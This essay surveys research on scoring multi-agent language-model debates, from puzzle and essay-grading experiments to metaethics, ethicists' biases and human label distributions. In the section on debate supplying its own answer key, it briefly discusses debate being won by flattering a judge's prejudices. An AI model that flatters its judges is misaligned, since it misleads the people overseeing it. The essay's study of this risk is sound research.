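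*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* argues that the two theorems describe different situations, and it proposes a system that tries to tell them apart. A leading agent answers alone and consults another agent only if it is uncertain. The expected gain in accuracy is then at least:

share of questions on which the leader is uncertain × chance that the consulted agents supply a correct seed × improvement when they do

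If these are 30%, 50% and 20 points, the gain is 3 points. The proof assumes that consulting agents without a correct seed does no harm on average. That is a strong assumption if models tend to follow confident mistakes.

Experiments with mixed teams give discussion some support. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once on cultural questions. Both were more accurate than alone in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of about 7%. But they beat models that reflected on their own answers in only 9 settings. When a larger model acted as judge, the final answer beat those models in 20 settings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the exchange from that of the judge. The comparison also didn't include a vote.

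The largest gains come from logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents had to work out everyone's role from clues such as one character saying that two others have the same role. Each agent first solved the puzzle alone, then discussed the characters one at a time with the other agents and could revise its answers after each discussion. A majority vote decided each role, and a stronger supervisor model could break ties.

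| Characters in the puzzle | Group vote: before → after | Single agents: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% → 69.3% | 35.3% → 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% → 46.7% | 27.1% → 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% → 36.0% | 22.7% → 44.9% |

The supervisor may have inflated the group's final scores, but it had no part in the individual agents' answers, which also improved greatly. These results don't fit a fair game, probably because an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, so a good argument is worth more than another vote. But Wu and colleagues did not compare the debate with agents that reworked the puzzle alone, character by character, so some of the gain may come from going through the puzzle again more carefully.

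The group's first vote was also less accurate than the average agent. This can happen when most voters are usually wrong, as when two weak agents often outvote a strong one.

### Agreement without better answers

Even on these puzzles, agents rarely corrected themselves when they were in a wrong majority. Agents in a correct majority ended the round with the right answer more than 97% of the time. In a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model that Wu and colleagues mention, 3.6% in one of its teams. These corrections were the changes most strongly associated with a correct final solution.

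Agreement and accuracy also moved in opposite directions in Wu and colleagues' regressions. Accuracy was lower and agreement higher on larger puzzles, while accuracy was higher and agreement lower on puzzles where the agents began without a clear majority. In both cases, agreement would have been a misleading guide to which answers to trust.

A few words in a prompt can be enough to produce agreement. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* kept the rules of the discussion fixed and varied what the prompts said about how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how readily they followed each other's opinions. On survey questions that have no correct answer, positive descriptions produced more unanimity than negative ones for both teams of models and all three kinds of relationship, although the agents had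 learned nothing new about the questions. If five agents agree that eating meat is wrong, the cause could therefore be a sentence telling them to trust one another.

The effect was less regular when compared with a prompt that didn't mention relationships. Positive descriptions raised agreement on the survey questions in only two of six cases, and they lowered accuracy on questions with correct answers in 10 of 12. Even telling the agents that their relationships were neutral lowered both agreement and accuracy in all 12, so a researcher can't assume that a neutral-sounding prompt has no effect.

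Prompts that made open-weight models follow one another led them to agree on wrong answers more often and did almost nothing to correct mistakes that most of the agents had made. When two of three agents agreed on a wrong answer, all three ended up agreeing on the correct one 4.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% when the prompts told agents to resist each other's opinions.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions closer to the contested statements here. The researchers took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 public issues from news articles, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Each agent received some of the relevant facts and a starting position. After every round, the researchers measured the *entropy* of the agents' positions, which is highest for an even split and zero for unanimity. Entropy fell steadily in discussions among GPT-4.1 agents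 and was much lower than in comparable discussions among people.

Wan and colleagues selected dilemmas on which people disagreed, so some of the gap between the agents and people was built into the sample. Their evidence about what the agents lost as they reached agreement is stronger. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news issues and could all read each other's messages, only 32% of the important facts still appeared in any agent's answer after three rounds. When the agents revised their answers alone for three rounds, 81% remained. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 agents kept more in discussion, at 65% and 72%.

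Wan and colleagues also asked each model the same questions without any discussion. The final majority matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the set of questions and who could read whose messages. Coin tosses would match about half the time, so the model's own opinion influenced the majority but was far from determining it. To the extent that this opinion shapes the result, agreement among several agents mostly repeats what one copy would have said alone.

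### A strict judge and a lenient one

A designer might try to prevent shared mistakes by giving agents opposite tendencies, hoping their errors cancel. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with judges that scored 600 Korean essays and 700 machine-written summaries of news articles. Two trained people had rated the essays for content, organisation and expression, and three people had rated each summary on four criteria.

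In the simplest arrangement, a single model scored each text from 1 to 5. In the debate, a strict judge and a lenient judge first scored each text independently. Over four more rounds, each received the other's previous scores and reasons and could change its own scores. The debate's outcome was the average of their final scores. Song and colleagues repeated this with six models from the GPT, Gemma and Qwen families, using the same model for both judges.

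Further variations changed one feature at a time. The table gives averages over the six models. "Error" is the root mean squared error against the human ratings, and "rank" is the Spearman correlation with them. The human raters gave the essays an average score of 3.49.

| Arrangement | Essay error | Essay rank | Average essay score | Summary error | Summary rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
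| Strict and lenient judges, debating | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.478 | 3.57 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges, debating | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The debate between the strict and lenient judges did worse than a single judge on both kinds of text. It scored the texts at the wrong level and ranked them less accurately.

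Running the strict judge alone separates the effect of its instructions from the effect of discussion. The instructions were to assume that an essay had flaws and to give a high score only on clear evidence to the contrary. They lowered its scores sharply, but it ranked the essays about as well as the single judge did.

Comparing the two neutral judges with a single judge isolates the effect of discussion. The pair's error was almost the same as the single judge's on the summaries and moderately higher on the essays, so discussion alone explains only a small part of the debate's poor result.

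Hiding the scores tests whether the judges were *anchoring*, or drifting towards the number they had just seen. If anchoring had caused the problem, letting the judges read only each other's reasons should have helped. Instead, the error rose on both kinds of text and the judges' scores ended further apart.

The opposing roles and the interaction together produced the error, although Song and colleagues conclude that most of it came from the roles rather than the interaction. On the essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.75 points below the human average and the lenient judge alone scored 0.09 above it. Averaging their scores without discussion would have given a result about 0.33 too low. After discussion, the scores were 0.59 too low, about four fifths of the way from the lenient judge's level to the strict judge's. On the summaries, the debate also ended closer to the strict judge.

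It isn't clear why the strict judge had more influence. It may be easier to point to a specific fault in a text than to general competence. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the lenient judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence.

The roles weren't equally extreme to begin with. The lenient judge's scores alone were close to the human average and had a smaller error than the single judge's. But it ranked the texts less accurately, so the smaller error doesn't make it the better judge. People had rated both sets of texts fairly high, which favours any judge that gives high scores.

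The error figures for the essays also depend on how Song and colleagues converted the human scores. People had rated content out of 25 and the other two criteria out of 10, and the researchers rescaled everything to a maximum of 5. A 15 out of 25 may not mean the same as a 3 on the models' scale, which the instructions describe as "average". The conversion can't explain the whole result, though, because the ranking of the essays got worse too.

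Using different models for the two roles didn't solve the problem. None of the four mixed pairings beat the best single judge. The essay error was 0.746 when Gemma3-27B was strict and Qwen3.5-9B lenient, but 1.143 with the roles reversed. One would expect such a large difference if the strict judge usually prevails.

The effect of debate varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Debate did not significantly change the essay error for Gemma3-27B or Gemma3-4B, and it reduced Gemma3-12B's error on the summaries from 0.575 to 0.490. It raised GPT-4o mini's essay error from 0.518 to 1.207.

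Agreement between the two judges did not show which debates had produced accurate scores. The two Gemma3-4B judges were still 0.56 points apart on the essays at the end, and the average of their scores had an error of 0.600. The two Qwen3.5-27B judges finished only 0.002 points apart, but their average had an error of 1.281, the largest of the six models.

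## What could count as the right answer to a value-laden question

Part of a value-laden question often has an ordinary right answer. For example, judging the claim "Raising the minimum wage would do more good than harm" requires forecasting the effects and weighing the gains against the losses. An evaluator can score the forecasts separately in the usual way, but philosophers disagree about whether the weighing can be right or wrong.

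### Separating the forecast from the weighing

The evaluator first has to specify the size of the rise, the place and the period. The debaters can then forecast how many jobs the rise would eliminate and how much more the remaining workers would earn. The Clark Center's poll of economists split the question in a similar way.

Suppose a debate ends with the forecast that, of every 100 low-wage workers, 97 would earn $1,500 more a year and 3 would lose jobs that paid $15,000. Let w be the number of dollars gained by workers who keep their jobs that would make up for one dollar lost by a worker who becomes unemployed. Then the rise does more good than harm if:

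97 × 1,500 > w × 3 × 15,000, or w < 3.2

Someone who sets w at 2 will agree with the statement and someone who sets it at 5 will disagree, though both accept the forecast. But if the forecast were that 8 workers would lose their jobs instead of 3, the break-even value of w would fall to 1.15, and the person who set it at 2 should disagree too.

This calculation ignores prices, profits and everything about a job except its pay, but it lets an evaluator tell a debate that got the jobs figure wrong from one that merely used an unpopular w. The jobs figure is harder to check than a forecast of tomorrow's weather, because nobody observes what employment would have been without the rise. Economists estimate it, usually from similar places that did not change their minimum wage.

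### Where facts and values don't separate cleanly

Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a farm "cruel" describes how it treats animals and also condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts *thick*, while "good" and "wrong" are *thin* because they describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out an argument by John McDowell that nobody can divide a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate evaluation. If the division were possible, an outsider could learn to apply the word to exactly the right cases without understanding what its users value, and McDowell thinks no outsider could do this.

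The word "cruel" shows why this is plausible. "Causes suffering" is too broad, because surgeons cause suffering too. "Causes unnecessary suffering" is closer, but deciding what is necessary means deciding which purposes justify the suffering, which is a value judgement.

Philippa Foot used thick concepts, such as rudeness, to argue that facts alone can sometimes establish a value judgement. She argued that it would be inconsistent to accept that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect but deny that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. If she is right, her argument breaks the rule, which philosophers trace to David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is", and a fact-checker could verify some moral claims.

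The usual reply is that the same reasoning works for words whose values many people reject. By that reasoning, an overt sexual display is "lewd" and therefore bad in some way, yet someone can agree that the display is overtly sexual without condemning it. This reply may not be decisive, because perhaps some displays are lewd even if a person dislikes the word, just as dried plums are prunes even if a person dislikes the word "prune". Philosophers also dispute whether the condemnation is part of such a word's meaning or just something people usually convey by using it.

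An evaluator can avoid the problem by replacing "cruel" with something measurable, such as injuries per animal or hours in a cage. This makes the statement easier to score but changes its meaning, so a debater who shows that injuries are rare hasn't shown that the farm isn't cruel.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, raises a related difficulty about concepts such as art and democracy, whose users never settle on one correct definition. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, where one team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. There are no points, judges or end of season, and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters call it the champions and try to convert the others. Everybody can see which team has the largest following at any moment, but the other teams' supporters don't accept that this makes it the best.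 A survey majority used as a reference for a value-laden question is limited in the same way, because it shows which answer is most popular but not whether that answer is right.

For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if applying it credits someone with a valued achievement, if the achievement has several parts that people can rank differently, and if changing circumstances can alter it unpredictably. The people who use the concept must also know that others contest their use and have some grasp of the others' criteria. In his example, teams bowl in different styles, and their supporters disagree about which team are the champions. Gallie argues that the teams are competing for the same title, and that their supporters are not just confusing two ideas such as fast bowling and straight bowling, as long as all the styles derive from an *exemplar*, an earlier team or tradition whose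 play they all accept as the way to play the game.

The idea of a fair wage seems to meet most of these conditions. People can rank equal treatment, reward for effort and provision for needs in different orders, though the shared exemplar is less obvious. If an evaluator picks one definition of "fair" to make a debate easy to score, that choice settles part of what the debaters were arguing about. Gallie still sees value in such arguments. He holds that good arguments and evidence sustain these disputes even though no argument can end them, and in his championship example a team can win over floating supporters by playing well.

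Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that accepting even an ordinary factual hypothesis involves a value judgment. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

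Decision theory makes this exact. If accepting a false claim costs a, and rejecting a true one costs b, then accepting a claim with probability p has the lower expected cost when:

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability threshold for accepting it is 0.5. If wrongly accepting it is nine times worse, the threshold is 0.9. Two fact-checkers who both think the mask statement is 80% likely to be true could therefore publish opposite verdicts because they weigh the two mistakes differently, even if they agree about every study.

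One remedy is to report the probability and let readers choose their own threshold. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, which requires the same kind of value judgement. This does not seem to follow, because a person can be 80% confident of something without first accepting a claim about the right level of confidence. An evaluator can also check such probabilities with the Brier score, which needs no threshold. Values can still influence which studies a researcher looks for and when the search stops, but they have less room to influence a probability than a verdict. An evaluator who wants to score the factual part of a debate should therefore ask for probabilities.

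### What could make the rest of the answer right

After the split, the evaluator still has no answer key for w or for most of the claim "It is wrong to eat meat". The answers such a key could contain depend on what, if anything, makes a value judgement correct.

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. This fits the way people argue. When one person says that eating meat is wrong and another denies it, both usually assume that somebody is mistaken. In *Faultless Disagreement*, the philosopher Max Kölbel sets out a short proof that they are right to assume so:

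1. A believes a claim, and B believes its negation.
2. If the claim is true, B believes something untrue.
3. If the negation is true, A believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. Therefore either A or B has made a mistake.

The proof works equally well for "sardines are tasty", which is a problem because most people would say that nobody has to be mistaken about that. Kölbel presents the proof as a puzzle to solve and rejects the fourth step as it stands.

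Realists also have to explain how anyone could find out which side is mistaken. Suppose two people know every relevant fact about animals and farming, reason without error and still disagree about eating meat. A realist has to say that one of them holds a false belief that better evidence or reasoning could not have prevented. Kölbel finds it puzzling that flawless thinkers could reach false conclusions. A realist can answer that real people never know every relevant fact and reason without error, so their disagreements don't show that flawless thinkers would disagree.

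If realism is correct, a match between a debate and a reference rating means much the same as it does for the mask statement. Both may be right, or both may be wrong in the same way. But evaluators can check mask ratings against new measurements, and they have no comparable check on moral ratings. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, take no position on whether actions can be good in this objective sense. They point out that objective goodness isn't yet available as a target for training AI systems. It isn't yet available for scoring them either.

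*Relativists* think that a value judgement can be true from one standpoint and false from another. This allows *faultless disagreement*, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation and neither has made a mistake. In Kölbel's example, Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the painters' work well and have thought about it, and it seems possible that neither should change her mind.

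The simplest kind of relativism says that when Olivia says Matisse is better, she is only reporting that she prefers him, so Felicity isn't contradicting her. Kölbel objects that this confuses two beliefs. Someone might prefer Matisse on Monday, study more paintings, and decide on Wednesday that Matisse isn't better. They will then say that their Monday belief about Matisse was false but their Monday belief about their own preference was true. Those two judgments can't both be correct if the beliefs had the same content.

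Kölbel instead changes the fourth step of the proof, so that a mistake means believing something that isn't true from one's *own* perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then contradict each other without either being at fault, but people can still be wrong by their own standards. Bob might think Grace Kelly was prettier than another actress, Mai Zetterling, only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, and he could discover his mistake by looking at a photograph.

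Relativism is harder to defend for moral questions than for questions of taste. Two people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty can let the disagreement stand, but someone who thinks slavery is wrong won't usually accept that its defenders are right from their own standpoint. Kölbel also discusses Huw Price's argument that people who didn't treat disagreement as a sign of error would lose a good reason to exchange arguments and learn from each other. Kölbel agrees that this matters but thinks the best system of communication allows faultless disagreement on some subjects and not on others.

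According to Crispin Wright, most theorists have come to reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. People who accept it don't have to be relativists. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the kind found in matters of taste is compatible with realism.

For a relativist, a reference rating is useful only if the raters share the standpoint the debate was meant to answer from. Suppose a judge who cares almost as much about animals as about people ends a debate at "agree" on the meat statement, while most survey respondents disagree. Both may be right from their own standpoints, so the mismatch isn't necessarily an error. A consensus debate is harder to check, because it isn't clear whose standpoint, if anyone's, several copies of a language model share. The evaluator would have to tell the models which standpoint to adopt before scoring the outcome.

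*Expressivists* think that value judgements express attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and don't describe anything. This explains why value judgements affect behaviour so directly. Someone who sincerely says that eating meat is wrong usually feels some reluctance to eat it. The encyclopedia compares a desire for world peace to the command "Shut up!", since neither can be true or false.

Expressivists have more trouble explaining disagreement. A. J. Ayer accepted that people can't dispute about values, and thought that when they seem to, they are disputing about related facts. But two people can agree on every fact about farm animals and still argue about whether eating meat is wrong. Simon Blackburn's more sophisticated expressivism allows attitudes to contradict each other. Kölbel replies that the proof then applies again, because its fourth step works without the word "true": if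 eating meat is not wrong, it is a mistake to judge that it is wrong. Some expressivists may be happy with this, since it lets them talk about moral mistakes as everyone else does.

*Error theorists*, such as J. L. Mackie, agree with realists that moral claims try to describe facts, but think these claims are false because there are no such facts. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special ability to detect them. The natural response is that we are more certain that torturing someone for fun is wrong than we are of any theory about which things can exist.

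If error theory is correct, every claim that something is wrong is false, and a system that always answered "false" to such claims would get a perfect score. If either expressivism or error theory is correct, a debate that matches a survey on the meat statement has reproduced a common attitude. An evaluator can still score the debaters' factual claims about farming.

*Idealised agreement* is a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on independent moral facts. John Rawls described moving back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, revising whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Jürgen Habermas argued that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected by it could accept it in a free discussion where only the better argument counts. One person can pursue Rawls's equilibrium alone, but Habermas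 thinks the people affected have to talk to each other.

Irving and Askell apply a version of reflective equilibrium to AI. The right answer to a value question could be the one people would give if somebody pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Irving and Askell propose debate as a way to approximate that answer. This definition has an advantage over a survey because it allows people to be wrong about their own values. When we change our minds after learning more, many of us already see the new view as a correction of the old one.

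But Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and cultures to remain after reflection, and they say it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They want an AI system to recognise these disagreements and choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or to leave the decision to further human deliberation if it can't. For some statements, the correct outcome would therefore be "people would still disagree", which isn't an option in an answer key limited to "agree" and "disagree".

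On this view, a debate outcome that matches an ordinary survey reproduces people's present opinions, which they might abandon after more thought. An outcome that differs from the survey could be what people would believe after more thought, or it could be a mistake. To tell which, the evaluator would need evidence of how reflection would change people's opinions.

### "No objective answer, so nothing to score"

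One might try to avoid all this by refusing to score debates about values. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Value-laden questions have no objective answers.
2. If a question has no objective answer, every answer to it is as good as any other.
3. If every answer is equally good, there is nothing to score in a debate about it.

The claim that value-laden questions have no objective answers is far from obvious. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) surveyed 1,785 professional philosophers and found that 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. A majority of philosophers can be wrong, but anyone who rejects their view needs an argument. The claim is also too broad, because the minimum-wage question includes a forecast about jobs, which has an objective answer.

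Even if a value question has no objective answer, some answers to it are worse than others. Suppose someone opposes eating fish only because they think fish are mammals. Their answer rests on an error, and they would probably want to correct it whatever they think about moral truth. The same goes for someone whose view of meat contradicts a principle they care about more. Corrections like these would rule out many answers. If there is no objective answer, several may remain, and the evaluator will have no grounds for ranking those.

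Even if all the final answers were equally good, the evaluator could still score other parts of the debate, such as whether a debater misquoted a study or made a poor forecast. The evaluator could also ask how well the outcome predicts a particular group's opinion, which has a factual answer even when the original question doesn't.

So the argument fails, although its warning is reasonable. Calling agreement with a majority "accuracy" requires a reason to think the majority tends to be right. It would be equally wrong to conclude from high agreement that moral questions have objective answers, because the models could have learned the majority's opinions from their training text.

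### When debate supplies its own answer key

If the right answer is what people would agree on after ideal reflection, debates are hard to score, because debate is itself one of the proposed ways to find out what that answer is. Irving and Askell observe that any method of aligning AI with human values is also a proposed definition of being aligned. If we took this literally and defined the right answer as whatever a debate produces, every debate would be 100% accurate by definition, even one won by flattering the judge's prejudices.

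Irving and Askell clearly don't want this result. They worry that debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses, so that a judge who enjoys hearing an ethical bias confirmed would get even more biased debates. Calling that a failure requires a standard from outside the debate.

A standard for checking the outcomes of debates is hard to find because debate would be most useful on questions that have no other source of truth. If another source existed, developers could train models on it directly. Nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct answer without one.

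Irving and Askell's first suggestion is to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. Success on these is encouraging for value-laden questions only if the ability to judge arguments carries over from one subject to another, which they list among the things still to test.

They also suggest using cases in which people know part of the right answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and randomly gave each one a white-sounding or an African American-sounding name. The names significantly changed the chance of a reply. Most people would agree that the name shouldn't affect who gets a call, even though nobody knows which of the imaginary applicants deserved one.

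An evaluator could give judges the same résumés under different names and see whether debate narrows the gap in callback rates. Suppose that judges call back 12% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 8% of the others before a debate, and 10.5% and 9.5% afterwards. The gap has fallen from four percentage points to one, which counts as an improvement even though nobody knows the correct callback rate. The test assumes that racial discrimination is wrong, but this is much less controversial than most of the questions one would want to debate. Irving and Askell mention that the original employers didn't know they were in an experiment. Judges who do know may discriminate less than they otherwise would.

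An evaluator could also collect a reference from people who have reflected in some other way. For example, a group could spend several weeks reading about farming and animal minds, questioning experts and discussing the meat statement, then record their ratings before any model debated it. This would fall far short of the ideal of unlimited time and all the world's knowledge. But the debate would no longer define the reference, so its outcome could differ from the reference. If it did, the evaluator would not know whether the people or the models had come closer to the ideal, and would have to read the arguments on both sides to form a view.

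### Can ethicists supply expert ratings?

Economists are the natural experts on the factual part of the minimum-wage statement. Philosophers who specialise in ethics are the nearest equivalent for the meat statement. They spend years studying moral arguments, and they know distinctions and objections that other people may never have considered.

Some evidence suggests that philosophers reason well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, cite one study in which philosophers did better than others on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In another, philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers.

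It is harder to show that philosophers reach better moral conclusions. Chess players can prove their skill by winning and weather forecasters by predicting rain correctly, but there is no list of correct moral answers to test philosophers against. Researchers therefore test whether philosophers' judgements change in response to factors that should make no difference. This tests the reliability of the judgements but not their validity.

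Early experiments of this sort mostly tested people without philosophical training. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that this let philosophers reply that the results didn't apply to them, an argument known as the *expertise defence*. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. They tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when someone else does it. Philosophers showed a bias about as large as everyone else's, but in the opposite direction.

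Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgments. One pair came from the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push someone in front of it. People were more likely to judge the two actions morally equivalent if they read the footbridge case first. Across this and other kinds of dilemma, the order affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers.

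The order even affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the *doctrine of double effect*, the view that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The pattern varied between principles, so this result is more tentative. It is still a problem for reflective equilibrium, in which people are supposed to use their principles to correct unreliable judgements about cases.

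Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their later study to give philosophers a good chance to do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to reflect carefully, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Participants rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

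Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that one programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read that 600 would die for certain under the first programme, which is the same result. People generally prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

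Order and wording substantially affected philosophers' answers, and no less than they affected the other academics' answers. Neither the instructions to reflect nor the delay reduced the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on these issues.

The result bears directly on reference ratings from ethicists, which will probably be collected by questionnaire too. Philosophers' published views are probably steadier than their questionnaire answers, and a 15-second delay is a poor substitute for years of work on a question. Someone collecting ratings can at least randomise the order and wording of the questions and average the answers. This prevents one arbitrary choice from shifting all the ratings in the same direction, but it doesn't show which version of a question produced the better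 judgement.

Philosophers also disagree with one another. The table shows what percentage of those surveyed by Bourget and Chalmers accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both permissible 48.0; products but not animals 26.5; neither 18.4; other 9.9 |
| Switch case | Divert the trolley 63.4; don't 13.3; other 23.4 |
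| Footbridge case | Push 22.0; don't push 56.0; other 22.0 |
| Best general theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0; deontology 32.1; consequentialism 30.6; other 18.2 |

Some rows add up to more than 100 because respondents could endorse several answers. Roughly, consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character the actions express. Because support is divided so evenly, a small panel's verdict could easily depend on which ethicists were chosen.

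The answers on meat show how fragile a majority label would be. In the survey, 48.0% of philosophers thought eating animals was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 44.9% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Among specialists in normative ethics, who study what makes actions right or wrong, the second figure was 48.7%. Bourget and Chalmers also cite an earlier study in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively on a scale from 0 to 9. The studies may be consistent, since someone can rate an act negatively without thinking it impermissible. But the "expert" answer to "It is wrong to eat meat" could change from no to yes depending on which philosophers an evaluator asked and how.

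Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, so the true shares could be somewhat different. Even if everyone had responded, a majority view would be weak evidence of moral truth. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

Ethicists may be more useful as raters of arguments than of conclusions. They could identify a hidden premise, a principle that a debater applies to dogs but not to pigs, or an important objection that neither side answered. There is better evidence that they do this well than that they choose the right conclusions. Ethicists who disagree about eating meat could also still agree that a particular argument against it is bad.

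## Using human disagreement as the reference

When people disagree about a statement, an evaluator can use the distribution of human labels as the reference. If 40 people in 100 say that eating meat is wrong and 60 say that it isn't, the reference is 40/60, and a debate does well if its outcome is close to that split.

### Why keep every answer

The idea comes from research on the data used to train and test AI systems. Developers usually have several people, called annotators, label each item, and treat the most common label as correct. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions such as "Does this image contain a bird?" but not for "Is this comment toxic?", which careful annotators can answer differently without any of them making a mistake. She draws on Aroyo and Welty, who treated annotators' answers as a range of reasonable interpretations, and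 on the *perspectivist* programme, which holds that people perceive the same item differently and that their separate labels are worth keeping.

Annotators also make mistakes, and Plank says that telling these apart from real variation remains an important challenge. Knowing the annotators' instructions helps. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) cites research showing that disagreement means different things under different instructions. A minority label may be an error if annotators had to apply a written rule, but it is part of the result if they had to report their own view, as in a survey on the meat statement.

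### What the debate has to deliver

A judged debate that ends in "agree" amounts to a 100/0 distribution, which can't match the opinions of a divided public. Replacing the verdict with a probability doesn't fix this, because a 0.6 probability that a statement is true doesn't mean that 60% of people accept it.

One remedy is to run the debate many times and count the verdicts. Another is to ask the judge to predict what share of people would agree, but the judge might get this right from memory without following the arguments.

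In a consensus debate, the evaluator could measure disagreement by counting the agents' final answers, but discussion tends to remove the differences between them. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round is enough to do this. Agents may also disagree for reasons unrelated to human opinion. In the moral debates of *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Llama 3.1 8B failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70B version, even though the dilemmas were equally divisive. *Knowing When to Escalate* uses disagreement between agents only as a possible sign that people should review a case, and doesn't assume that it mirrors human differences in values.

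### Measuring the distance between two distributions

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the debate's distribution and Q the human one. The calculation compares each with their average, M:

M = (P + Q) / 2

divergence = ½ Σ P × log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q / M)

Each sum runs over the possible answers, and an answer with a share of zero in a distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

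Take a debate that always ends in "agree" (100/0) and a public that splits 50/50. The average is 75/25. The first sum is log₂(1 / 0.75), or 0.415. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 0.208. Half of each gives 0.31. The same steps produce the other figures here:

| Debate outcome (agree/disagree) | People split 50/50 | People split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
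| 50/50 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0/100 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Siding with the majority rightly incurs a smaller penalty than siding with the minority. But a system that answers 50/50 to everything does very well on divisive questions, even though its answer doesn't depend on the question. A fair test therefore needs some questions on which people mostly agree, and a second measure of whether the system can distinguish these from divisive ones. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses the variance of the answers, p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, and checks whether the predicted variance rises and falls with the human variance. A system that always answers 50/50 fails this check because it predicts the same variance every time.

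The divergence also ignores the order of the answers, so on a five-point scale it treats a shift from 4 to 5 like a shift from 4 to 1. And the reference is only a sample. If 25 people answer a question on which the public is evenly split, the share who say yes can fall anywhere between 30% and 70%.

A simpler test is whether a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each opinion, and any two of them agreed 69% of the time. The best current models agreed with the annotators almost as often.

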